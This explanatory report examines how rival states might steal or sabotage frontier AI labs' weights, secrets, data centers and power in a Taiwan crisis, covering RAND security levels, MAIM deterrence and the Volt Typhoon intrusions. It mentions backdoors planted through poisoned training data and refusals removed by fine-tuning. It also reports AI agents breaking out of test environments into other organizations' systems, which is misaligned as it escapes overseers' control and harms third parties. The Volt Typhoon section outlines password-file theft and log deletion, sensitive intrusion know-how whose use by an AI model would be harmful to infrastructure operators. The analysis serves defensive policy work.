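# State espionage and sabotage against frontier AI labs in a great-power crisis

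## What could be stolen or sabotaged, and how lab security is rated

Frontier labs are the companies and institutes that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most of the leading ones are American, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek are some months behind. Recent writing on AI and national security often claims that a crisis between great powers, most often one over Taiwan, would make rival states try harder to steal the labs' models and research secrets, and to disrupt the data centers and power grids that AI depends on. If that is right, it matters whether security planned for peacetime would hold in a crisis.

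No great-power crisis has yet tested the claim or the labs' security, but China keeps steady military pressure on Taiwan. *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update* (Connell, 2026) reported 294 Chinese military flights around the island in November, the most of any month in 2026, with 49 on a single day. But the total was 27% below that of November 2025, and China announced no named exercise. *What China's Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn't* (Yang, 2026) judged that the wider surge in the Western Pacific that autumn probably came from several overlapping operations rather than one coordinated exercise. Anyone assessing the claim therefore has to reason from related evidence and be specific about what an attacker would want to steal or sabotage.

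### The four assets

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and they hold its abilities. RAND (2024), an American policy research organization, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief who copies the weights avoids that cost and needs only enough chips to run the model and its architecture, the structure that its designers fix before training. Running the model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments) at the time of the report, and a thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

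A stolen copy also lacks many of its owner's safeguards. A lab runs its model on its own servers, where it can monitor requests, block dangerous ones and close abusers' accounts, but it can do none of this once a thief runs the weights elsewhere. The lab also trains the model itself to refuse certain requests, but a thief can remove those refusals by fine-tuning, a short round of further training on examples of the thief's choosing. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, the RAND report's first author, concluded that "there's almost nothing to stop an actor from being able to abuse the model". Newer models will overtake a stolen one, but Nevo thought the theft might still put the thief years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. How much the model's aging matters depends on its purpose, and a state that wants a strong hacking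 tool for a confrontation of a few weeks would have little reason to care about next year's models.

That purpose has become more realistic. Andrew Lohn, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told a US congressional commission in April 2026 that the leading models were starting to give a tactical advantage, especially in hacking. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, added that when a lab holds a model back from general release, as Anthropic then did with Claude Mythos, China has to steal it to learn what it can do.

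An attacker can sabotage a model by deleting its weights, though a lab with good backups would recover. More subtly, an attacker may alter the weights or training data to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only on a chosen trigger. Lohn pointed to research in which 250 planted documents were enough to do this. Nevo noted in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that a company might underinvest in preventing backdoors because one meant for wartime does the company no harm in peacetime.

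Algorithmic secrets are the methods and know-how for training better models, held in code, documents and people's heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), says that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A stolen method improves every model the thief trains afterwards, whereas stolen weights provide only one model. The report's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique of training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers. A rival who had obtained it before publication would have gained no usable model, but would have had the advantage in each generation that followed. To benefit from a stolen method, however, the thief needs time and its own chips, data and engineers. Weights therefore look like the more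 urgent target in a short crisis, while algorithmic secrets matter more in the long rivalry around it.

Secrets are also harder to guard than weights. Frontier weights fill terabytes, so a lab has some chance of noticing someone copying them out, but some of the field's most important ideas could be explained in a phone call. Lohn saw the problem growing as companies write down their working knowledge in files that AI systems can read, since spies can copy those files too. Sabotage is less useful against secrets, because researchers keep their knowledge when someone wrecks their files, but an attacker could still slow a lab by corrupting its code or experiments.

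The targets for theft differ between the United States and China. Chinese companies lead in open models, whose weights anyone can download, so an American intelligence service would gain nothing by stealing those weights. It would instead look for methods and unreleased models. Chinese data centers are as vulnerable to sabotage as American ones.

Labs train and run their models in data centers, which are buildings full of specialized chips. Data centers matter to spies because the weights have to be there while in use. Some leaks don't require breaking into the network. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, described an attack that reconstructs the architecture of a small model from the power consumption of the hardware running it. A saboteur who disables a data center stops training and cuts off everyone who relies on the models, now including armed forces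 and large parts of the economy. The *Foreign Affairs* article *America’s Endangered AI* (2026) adds that attackers also want to convince national leaders that their own AI systems will fail them in a crisis. A few well-timed faults might be enough to do this.

A rival could also reach a lab through its supply chain. In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the American firm Gladstone AI warned that data centers built from existing components could contain Chinese "trojan horses". Suppliers could also do harm by delaying deliveries. Gladstone expected shipments of Chinese-made generators and transformers to slow down just when American operators needed them for repairs, according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. Lohn thought that Beijing may likewise fear depending on foreign technology that a rival could cut off in a crisis.

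Labs have less control over electricity than over any other asset. An attacker could steal little from the power system except passwords and network plans that would help a later attack, so the gain would come from sabotage. Cutting the power stops a data center once its backup supply runs out, and the attacker never has to get past the lab's own defenses. The same grid usually feeds homes and hospitals, so attacking it would be a far graver act than attacking one company.

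### Spying, damage and the approach of war

Security engineers sort these harms by whether they breach confidentiality, integrity or availability. Espionage, the secret taking of information, breaches confidentiality. Sabotage breaches integrity by corrupting a system, or availability by stopping it. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), written by a task force that includes security staff from the labs, is meant to protect all three.

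Theft and sabotage carry different risks for the state that attempts them. Undetected spying has no political consequences, and states routinely spy on one another without going to war over it. A data center outage is noticed within minutes, and the owner's government may retaliate. Quiet corruption carries a risk somewhere in between. But theft and sabotage often require the same groundwork. An intruder inside a power company's network can copy files today and open circuit breakers next year, which is why governments worry about pre-positioning, or gaining hidden access in peacetime for use in a later conflict.

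A crisis is a confrontation between great powers in which war is a real possibility but has not begun. Fear of starting a war still restrains both sides. Once war begins, much of that restraint disappears, and missiles become an option alongside malware. Almost all the evidence comes from peacetime or war. Known thefts of AI technology took place in peacetime, and the clearest attacks on data centers and grids took place in wars, so neither shows directly what a state would do in a crisis.

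### Who could do it

Most published work treats American labs as the victims and China as the main attacker, followed by Russia. Other states are also capable attackers, and the United States is among the most capable. RAND cites a *Washington Post* report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011 and planned to place millions of physical and digital implants. RAND also reports that the US Defense Department set aside at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and that an FBI director implied in 2023 that China had more than 175,000 hackers. North Korea, a much poorer country, allegedly spends between $400 million and $800 million a year on cyber operations.

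These numbers are old and count different things, so they cannot be used to rank the states. But they show that several governments have people and money on a scale no company's security team can match. Chinese labs have as much reason to fear American agencies as American labs have to fear Chinese ones, even if far less about American operations becomes public.

### RAND's five grades

In a 2024 report, RAND created matching scales for attackers and defenses, based largely on interviews with experts. Operational capacity (OC) grades attackers by their people, time and money. Security level (SL) grades the protection around a model's weights, and each level is meant to stop attackers with the same OC number.

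| Grade | Attacker (OC) | Matching protection (SL) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur: one person, several days, up to $1,000 | Likely stops amateurs; ordinary commercial security products |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets: one skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Likely stops most such attempts; weights only on servers, and encrypted |
| 3 | A criminal group: ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with legitimate access | Likely stops criminal groups and insiders; staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
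| 4 | A routine operation by a leading state: 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Likely stops most such operations; hardware limits how fast data can leave |
| 5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states: 1,000 specialists, years, up to $1 billion | Could plausibly stop most such operations; weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use |

The claim about a crisis mostly concerns OC5, the highest grade of attacker. An OC5 operation has about 1,000 specialists, including hackers and experts in human intelligence and physical operations, with knowledge years ahead of anything public. They work for years on a budget of up to $1 billion, using networks and access that their state has built up over decades. RAND hedges even about SL5, the security level it matched to OC5. It describes SL5 as a system that someone could "plausibly" claim would stop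 most OC5 operations, whereas the lower levels would "likely" stop most operations by the attackers they are matched to.

The same states run both OC4 and OC5 operations, and the difference is largely one of priority rather than skill. RAND estimates that a top cyber power can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. A crisis would move AI labs, or the grids that supply them, from a rival's OC4 targets to its OC5 targets, with perhaps a hundred times the budget. Even with that budget, an operation that takes years will not fit into a crisis that lasts weeks unless the attacker did most of the work beforehand.

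A lab's security level is a poor guide to how well it would withstand sabotage. RAND rated protection against the theft of weights and left aside the integrity and availability of the system. Security levels for weights also don't cover off-site infrastructure, such as a substation ten miles away. The SL5 benchmark ranks security above availability, so staff may not plug outside equipment into the isolated network even to fix an urgent fault. That rule makes sense as protection against theft, but it could lengthen the outage after an attack.

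### What the claim needs

A crisis endangers the labs in the way the claim supposes only if it makes a rival more willing to attack, the rival has the means to do so, and the labs' defenses are too weak to stop it.

The will is the hardest to establish, because no government has yet had to make this decision. Theory and the record of what states did to data centers, grids and networks in recent conflicts both bear on it. Lohn gives some reason for doubt, calling China's incentives to steal American AI mixed. In his view, Chinese developers compete more for reach, with cheap and freely available models, than for the best system, and the government blocks American AI services at home. It is also wary of foreign models that may contain planted triggers, and a stolen model would raise the same suspicion. But these incentives concern theft in peacetime, and a government that sees little profit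 in copying a rival's model might still want to switch it off.

The evidence on attackers' means is firmer. Government investigators have looked for hidden access to infrastructure, and criminal cases and company disclosures record attempts to spy on AI firms. These sources can show that an attacker got in or had access in place, but not that it would have used that access to do damage, and they leave out intruders whom nobody caught.

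The evidence on defenses consists mostly of experts' ratings of how labs would fare against a state and technical studies of how data centers, power supplies and training runs cope with damage. The date of a source matters here. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concluded that builders could now use proven technologies to construct SL5 facilities for running already-trained models. That conclusion does not cover training new models or the everyday research around training, where most of the algorithmic secrets are.

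## Theory: why a crisis might raise the payoff from attacking AI labs

The usual argument that a crisis would endanger AI labs is about incentives: higher stakes make an attack worth more. A small model shows what this leaves out. Suppose that a government attacks only if it expects to gain more than it loses:

p × V > C + q × E

Here p is the chance that the attack succeeds, and V is the value of success. C is the cost of mounting the attack, q is the chance that the victim catches and names the attacker, and E is what the attacker loses if that happens. Nobody has measured any of these, so the numbers below are illustrative.

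| Situation | p | V | C | q | E | Gain (p × V) | Cost (C + q × E) | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | 0.2 | 100 | 5 | 0.5 | 40 | 20 | 25 | No |
| Crisis: value of success doubles | 0.2 | 200 | 5 | 0.5 | 40 | 40 | 25 | Yes |
| Crisis: value doubles, but exposure could start a war | 0.2 | 200 | 5 | 0.5 | 100 | 40 | 55 | No |
| Open war: exposure costs little | 0.2 | 200 | 5 | 0.5 | 10 | 40 | 10 | Yes |

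In peacetime the government holds back because its expected loss of 25 exceeds its expected gain of 20. Doubling the value of success reverses the decision, and the usual argument stops there. But a government that fears starting a war also has more to lose from exposure. If E rises from 40 to 100, the attack is less attractive than it was before the crisis, even with the value doubled. At that doubled value, the attack is worthwhile only if E is below 70. Whether a crisis raises the payoff therefore depends at least as much on whether the loss from exposure rises or falls as on how badly a rival wants the models.

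The model is crude. It treats a state as a single calculating decision-maker, although intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals without making a new decision each time. The model's values would also differ between theft and sabotage. V is the difference between succeeding and doing nothing, so it can be high for a government that expects to lose badly by waiting, even if the attack brings it nothing new.

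### How a crisis would change the numbers

A successful attack is probably worth more to both sides in a crisis. Armed forces that use frontier models for hacking, planning or intelligence would be hurt most by losing them in the weeks when war looks likely. Taiwan's factories make nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, so a blockade of the island would also cut off replacements and make every chip already running in a data center more valuable. Damage that a lab could repair within months in peacetime might then last as long as the blockade.

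The cost of exposure is harder to predict. In peacetime, a government that finds an intruder in a data center or a power company may protest, bring charges or impose sanctions. In a crisis, it may take the same intrusion as preparation for an attack. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, notes that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Even a small chance of that makes E very large. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy adds that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power that the victim may see an attack as more serious than the attacker intended. Both points suggest that E rises in a crisis, which would protect the labs.

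Open war removes much of that protection. Delaney thinks Chinese leaders might find it psychologically hard to start attacks on American AI infrastructure, but that such attacks would seem "less outlandish" once fighting over Taiwan had begun. If so, the labs may be in most danger at the end of a crisis, just before war begins. A government that has secretly decided on war no longer gains anything from restraint. It also has a reason to use its hidden access at once, before the other side goes on a war footing and finds it.

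An attacker might instead try to lower q through deniable sabotage. Delaney's examples include secretly hiring local criminals to cut fiber-optic cables or damage a data center's grid connection. But in a crisis the rival is the obvious suspect for any failure, and the victim may blame it even for an accident.

An attacker that starts from nothing may need months to steal weights and set the model up on its own chips, while a crisis may last only weeks. Sabotage can use pre-positioned access, so the attacker has already done most of the work and is more likely to succeed. In the row where fear of war stops the attack, raising p from 0.2 to 0.3 would lift the gain to 60 against a cost of 55, making the attack worthwhile again. A crisis should therefore favor sabotage over theft if the attacker prepared for it in peacetime. Theft is better suited to the long rivalry before a crisis, unless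 the attacker already has access close to the weights when the crisis begins.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In the best-known theory of AI sabotage, V is so large that little else in the formula matters. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). They considered a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that controlled such a system alone might build weapons that overcame its rivals' nuclear deterrents, and a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone. Since either outcome threatens a rival's survival, they expect the rival to sabotage the project before either can happen. If each side knows this, neither dares to pursue such a project. They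 call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of nuclear strategy.

The most worrying activity described in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no people involved. The paper's example is 10,000 copies of a model that is as good as a world-class researcher and works 100 times as fast. Even if overall progress sped up only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year. Rivals who tolerate a lead of a few months today might therefore find it intolerable later.

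Hendrycks and colleagues set out the possible attacks as a ladder, from least to most severe:

1. Espionage against a developer's buildings, staff devices and workplace messages.
2. Covert sabotage, in which they include the theft of weights along with hidden attacks that spoil a training run or make chips fail more often.
3. Overt cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them, and the deletion of code.
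4. Physical attacks on data centers or power plants.
5. Wider hostilities, such as strikes on many data centers or threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They think the lower rungs are easy to reach, since a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone is enough to spy on most AI companies. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so a disappointing result need not arouse suspicion. They compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. They consider defense against the upper rungs hopeless, because no one can currently protect an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles. Building underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and a rival could sabotage the site during construction.

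"Superintelligence Strategy" describes mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) as the situation that already exists, but argues that states must maintain it. Each side should understand the steps of escalation and know that the other is ready to take them, so that neither mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. The paper recommends that states build data centers far from cities and avoid fortifying them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defenses. States should also improve their cyberattacks so that they never need missiles, and keep AI chips away from extremists and rogue regimes that threats may not deter. They need to be able to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service, at first through spying and later through inspections, which might one day use an AI that reports only whether a site complied. The standoff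 is meant to be temporary, giving states time to agree on something better.

In the model, most of these measures keep p high or lower E. MAIM is meant to create stability by making sabotage easier and safer for the attacker, so it conflicts with efforts to secure the labs. Hendrycks and colleagues want security good enough to stop terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, but they call security against a superpower implausible. They argue that it would take years and drive out the many Chinese nationals who work at American AI companies. Delaney concludes that anyone who wants MAIM to work should not want labs to reach SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels. Rivals that could neither watch nor hack a project would be more likely to bomb it.

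The theory treats progress in AI as the trigger for attacks on AI labs, and that progress could happen without a crisis. It does not predict that a crisis over Taiwan would lead to attacks. But a state that had prepared to disable a rival's superintelligence project would have the same tools available in such a crisis.

### The critics and the reply

Critics have disputed nearly every part of this calculation. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, RAND, 2025) and Mazarr's later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argue that neither country can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, so a threat to attack is not credible. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, they argue, and there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. If each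 side watched the other for signs of a breakthrough, the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". The RAND critics also doubt that the threat would deter anyone, since a state that halts its program out of fear loses about as much as one whose program a rival destroys.

The objection about hundreds of targets is strongest against a bombing campaign and weaker against a cyberattack that spoils one training run or a strike on one of the few very large sites. The missing threshold is the harder problem because it affects every rung of the ladder.

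*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest article in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, argues that states can count a rival's chips and data centers, but progress also comes from new algorithms and more efficient use of data, which are much harder to see. Senior American policymakers, for example, professed surprise when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. A state might see a rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistake this for a dash to superintelligence and attack, or it might miss a real breakthrough. Since each side knows that the other could attack by mistake, each has a reason to strike early.

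Outsiders can see quite a lot. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, used commercial satellite images to examine a Chinese AI site. It estimated the site's power capacity from the cooling equipment on its roofs, and inferred that buildings were running from water vapor and the blur of moving fans. Intelligence agencies can presumably do better. But the study's 90% range for the site's computing power runs from the equivalent of 36,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 141,000, and the images don't show what the chips are training. The study therefore supports the critics on the question that matters most to a government deciding whether to attack.

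Peter Wildeford and Delaney compared MAIM with nuclear deterrence and found that it lacked most of what made nuclear deterrence work. A missile launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves in small steps, so a state can advance without ever crossing a clear line. The victim of a nuclear strike can see who launched it and be confident of striking back, but sabotage of AI is hard to trace and may fail, since a developer can rebuild a data center or move its training elsewhere. The target can also deter sabotage by threatening to retaliate. Finally, governments regard training a model as normal and firing missiles at a data center as unacceptable, and MAIM would require that to change.

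In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025), Hendrycks and Khoja replied that many of these complaints were about racing toward superintelligence. Poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs, they argued, would push states into conflict even if no one had thought of MAIM. They rejected the comparison with retaliation because in MAIM a state acts before the danger arrives, as the United States has done against Iran's nuclear program, so it matters little whether the victim can identify the attacker. They argued that a fully automated research effort is a usable red line and that most projections give rivals months or years to respond to one. They also argued that vague red lines can deter, since no rival has brought down the US power grid with a cyberattack, although Washington has never said exactly what would provoke a response.

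This last example is weak support, because the grid would also have survived if rivals had no reason to attack it in peacetime. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that MAIM can work without attribution, yet they want early, limited sabotage to serve as a warning to a rival that it has gone too far. A developer whose training run fails for no visible reason gets no such warning. If attackers could stay anonymous, q would fall toward zero, and so would the expected penalty for exposure. Sabotage would then become tempting even when nothing close to a state's survival was at stake.

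Delaney put the chance at about 70% that China would expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he thought it about 60% likely that China would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, and 60% likely that the United States would then back down. Together, these estimates give about a 25% chance that MAIM works as its proponents describe. They are one analyst's judgment. For lab security, the more relevant figure is the roughly 42% chance of such attacks, whether or not they lead to a settlement.

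Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly, through many small steps, and so doubts that any single moment would justify a preventive war. By his reading, Chinese experts see the contest as gradual and care as much about spreading AI through the economy as about having the best model. He wants the two governments to promise not to attack each other's AI programs, and wants to make those programs more resilient by dispersing, hardening and duplicating them. Two other RAND researchers, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also propose in *The AGI Rideout Strategy* to deter conflict by making the AI ecosystem harder to disrupt. Resilience lowers p, so it discourages attacks during a Taiwan crisis as well as during a race to superintelligence. MAIM lacks this benefit because it needs AI projects to stay vulnerable.

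### How much a thief would gain

Even a flawless theft may bring less than it first appears to, because the thief needs chips to run the model. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, gives the United States about seven times China's computing capacity, while Avi Parrack of the research organization Forethought puts the ratio at about nine to one. The gap in chip production is wider. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest AI data centers in China, and Cottier and Bye estimate its computing power at about 81,000 H100 equivalents. Colossus 2, the SpaceX data center in Tennessee that is the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much. Horinger should reach 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028, according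 to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page.

The shortage limits how widely China could use a stolen model, but China could still use one. If each running copy needed 100 H100-class chips, Horinger alone could run about 800 copies, each handling many requests at once. This would be far too little to serve China's economy, but it might be enough for a hacking campaign or a team of weapons researchers. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) still offers a reason for American confidence. With nine times the computing power, the United States could set several AI defenders against every AI attacker, even if both sides had equally good models.

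If chips are the real American advantage, as Parrack argues, then China would gain less from stealing weights than from sabotage. A theft would give it a copy of the best model but leave the chip gap as wide as before. Only damage to data centers or their power supply would narrow the gap. American planners could reason similarly about China, whose developers have fewer chips to lose and more trouble replacing them. Epoch AI estimates that by August 2026 Horinger held about 11% of all the Ascend 910C chips Huawei had sold. For both countries, the chip gap therefore weakens the case for theft in a crisis and strengthens the case for sabotage.

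In a crisis, spies may also have more valuable targets than AI labs. The military will want a state's few top-priority operations aimed at enemy fleets, air defenses and command networks. The model can include this as part of C, since using the best team against a lab means giving up whatever else that team could have achieved. In the row where the value of success has doubled and E is still 40, a next-best target worth 20 would raise C from 5 to 25 and the total cost to 45, so attacking the lab would no longer be worthwhile. The effect should be largest for theft, which needs scarce experts for a long time, and smaller for triggering hidden access that another team set up years before. It shrinks as armed forces come to depend on the labs, because a lab that supplies a military is itself a military target.

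Strong open models lower the value of theft too. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US government commission, describes how wide use of China's open models leads to improvements, which attract more users. Developers have made more than 100,000 variants of the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Luong credits this openness with keeping Chinese labs close to the frontier despite their shortage of chips. The labs can also narrow the gap through distillation, which copies some of a stronger model's ability by training on its answers. Theft would gain them only the remaining American lead, which Dan Wang puts at six to nine months.

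In ordinary competition, the average lead over open models may not be worth a major operation. In a crisis, that average matters less than the lead in particular skills such as hacking, where an unreleased model may be far ahead of anything available for download. The availability of open models also does not protect data centers from attack. A rival that can stay close by copying has less reason to fear being left behind, and so less reason to attack. Delaney lists this among the reasons China might never resort to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja argue conversely that Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of stealing the best models or disrupting their development. Securing the weights without also protecting data centers and power could therefore push a rival from theft toward sabotage.

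### Two scenarios and what has changed

Two widely read forecasts describe this as a sequence of events. The forecasters chose the events, so the forecasts are arguments about what could happen, not evidence that it will. In "Situational Awareness" (June 2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that American labs were so poorly secured that their key algorithmic secrets would soon reach China. His worst case was the theft of weights for a model that could automate AI research, just as progress was about to accelerate, which would leave the United States with a close rival and no time to be careful.

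*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, has China steal the weights of the leading American model early in 2027. Washington responds with cyberattacks on China's main AI project, which do little damage because the project has isolated its systems. Both countries then move forces around Taiwan. The theft helps cause the crisis, whereas most warnings assume that the crisis comes first. The theft doesn't win China the race, because a lack of chips keeps it three to six months behind through 2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*.

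Some of their assumptions now look doubtful. They estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%, and expected this five-to-one ratio to hold through 2027. The late-2026 estimates of seven or nine to one are based on different counting methods, but they don't suggest that China is catching up. In the scenario, China also starts to pool its chips in a single national project in 2026. Luong described an open ecosystem of many labs in March of that year, though a secret project could exist alongside it. Aschenbrenner treated the decisive ideas as American secrets that needed guarding, but R1 then showed that a Chinese lab could make important advances in algorithms itself.

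In both forecasts, labs developed AI as fast as they could. According to Parrack, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, along with Elon Musk, have since called for "pacing" the frontier, which means deliberately developing new models more slowly than the labs could. They did so after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments and into other organizations' systems. A lab that slows down on purpose depends more on its rivals being unable to steal its technology.

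### What a plan for safe AI would lose

Many plans for developing AI safely rely on a lead, because a developer that is well ahead can spend months testing a model, or stop to fix a problem, without falling behind. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China or another state can erase it overnight by stealing weights, copying secrets or distilling models. He lists time to improve security among the benefits of pacing, but labs would need that security from the day they slow down, before they had time to build it. A theft in that period would also change how the victim behaved. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials who fear falling behind may accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI.

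Stealing a model's weights also removes the lab's safeguards on their use. A state that steals weights may then fail to protect them, so the harm may spread beyond one capable government. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that publicly releasing weights that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction could be far worse than a superpower stealing them, because nobody can undo the release.

Trust between the rivals also suffers, and any agreement to slow down depends on it. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) makes an American slowdown conditional on Chinese restraint. Mazarr proposes promises of mutual restraint but admits that the two governments trust each other too little for promises alone to work. They would need to check on each other, but spying that reveals a rival's progress can also reveal its methods. A government that has caught the other side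 stealing will find it hard to accept that side's inspectors.

A single theft can break the lead, the safeguards and the agreement at once, though a safety plan may treat them as separate layers, so that if one fails the others still hold. If each layer had an independent 10% chance of failing, all three would fail together one time in a thousand. If there is a 10% chance of a theft that breaks all three, the chance of losing everything at once is also close to 10%, about a hundred times higher. These numbers, too, are only illustrative, but this shared risk is why weak security does more damage to such a plan than any other single flaw.

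Unlike theft, sabotage of data centers or the power grid would reduce computing power, which Parrack's case for pacing depends on. Secretly corrupting a training run would also make safety research harder to interpret, because developers who found a model behaving dangerously could not easily tell whether their methods had failed or an enemy had interfered. Delaney notes that even without breaking in, China could claim to have planted backdoors in American models, and the claim alone might stop the United States from trusting them with sensitive work.

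## Government investigations of hidden access to infrastructure

American investigators have found intruders in the networks of companies that provide the country's power, water, transport and communications, and they believe some are there to cause outages in a future crisis. The best-documented case is Volt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for a hacking group that the US government attributes to the Chinese state.

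Microsoft described the group publicly in May 2023. According to Bamber and Shelley's *Major Cyber Incident* (2026), it concluded with medium confidence that the hackers were building the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a crisis. American agencies then examined victims' networks, and within a year they were more confident than Microsoft had been.

### The February 2024 advisory

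The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps American utilities and other essential services defend their networks, wrote the advisory *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI.

The agencies confirmed that Volt Typhoon had broken into the office networks of multiple organizations, mostly in communications, energy, transportation, and water and wastewater. The victims were on the mainland and in US territories, including Guam, a Pacific island with large American military bases. In some networks, they saw signs that the hackers had kept access for at least five years. The agencies judged "with high confidence" that the group was pre-positioning itself to reach and disrupt the systems that run physical equipment.

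In American intelligence usage, a high-confidence judgment is supported by good information but can still be wrong. The agencies had firsthand evidence of the break-ins from helping victims respond, but their conclusion about purpose was an inference about Beijing's intentions. Agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain joined the warning, but the assessments they added were about their own countries' exposure. Canada's agency thought the direct threat to Canada was probably lower than the threat to the United States, and those of Australia and New Zealand wrote that their infrastructure could be vulnerable to similar activity.

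### From a firewall to a substation

Volt Typhoon first studies its target, including the network's layout, its security measures and the people who run it. It then breaks in through equipment that faces the internet, such as a router, a firewall or the gateway that staff use to connect from home. It often uses a published flaw that the owner has not fixed, but it also finds and exploits zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the maker. In one confirmed case it probably entered through an unpatched firewall that also stored an administrator's login details.

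Once inside a Windows network, the hackers try to steal the file that holds the names and scrambled passwords of all its accounts. Windows locks this file while the server is running, so they use Windows' own backup command to take a snapshot of the disk and copy the file from that. They probably unscramble the passwords on their own machines, where the victim can't see them doing it, and can then log in as almost anyone.

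This technique is known as living off the land. The intruders use legitimate accounts and tools already on the system and rarely install malware, so malware scanners have little to find. To detect them, a company must know how its administrators normally behave, and CISA warned that many organizations have no such baseline. The hackers also deleted selected logs to hide their activity, and in some cases they may have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours so as not to trigger an alert.

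In the last stage, the hackers move from office computers to operational technology, the systems that open valves, trip circuit breakers and control other machinery. At one water utility, they connected with an administrator's password and spent nine months moving from server to server. They reached a machine next to the operational systems, where they listed the saved connections in a remote-login program. Those connections potentially gave them access to water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation.

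The advisory describes only one confirmed case in which Volt Typhoon moved into a control system, from which it could have reached a second. So in 2024 the agencies had mostly found intruders who were within reach of the controls but still at least one step from causing an outage. The agencies and companies tracking the group have not reported any outage that it caused.

### Why the agencies saw more than spying

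The agencies wrote that the group's targets and behavior did not fit traditional espionage. Spies choose victims that hold valuable information, and a small water utility has little that a foreign government would want. Several victims were small organizations of this kind that served larger ones or important places.

The hackers also did very little with their access. After stealing passwords they mostly went quiet, then returned to check that the passwords still worked. In one case they probably copied the password file from three servers over four years. This is a lot of effort for a network that yields no steady flow of secrets, but it makes sense if they needed to be able to log in on an unknown future date.

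The intruders took information that would help a saboteur. They collected diagrams and documents from one file server about control systems, relays and switchgear, the equipment that directs and cuts off electric current. In other networks, they tried manufacturers' default passwords on operational equipment. Either action could be ordinary espionage, since intelligence agencies also want to know how a rival's grid works. But together with the silence and the choice of victims, they more likely indicate preparation for disruption.

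### Takedown and return

In January 2024, just before the advisory, the US Justice Department announced that it had disrupted the KV Botnet, as The Record's *CISA, FBI warn of China-linked hackers pre-positioning* recounts. The botnet was a network of hijacked home and small-office routers that the group used to hide where its traffic came from. Disrupting it did not secure the utilities' own systems, so each victim still had to find and remove the intruders itself.

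Axios' *China's Volt Typhoon shows signs of returning* (2024) reported that the group quickly set up new servers to replace the disguise, and that by September the security company SecurityScorecard had seen it moving traffic through hijacked routers in New Caledonia. A more elusive replacement was already in use before the takedown. The American telecommunications company Lumen first saw consistent activity on it in November 2023 and tracked it for three years before publishing *Silent Train* (2026).

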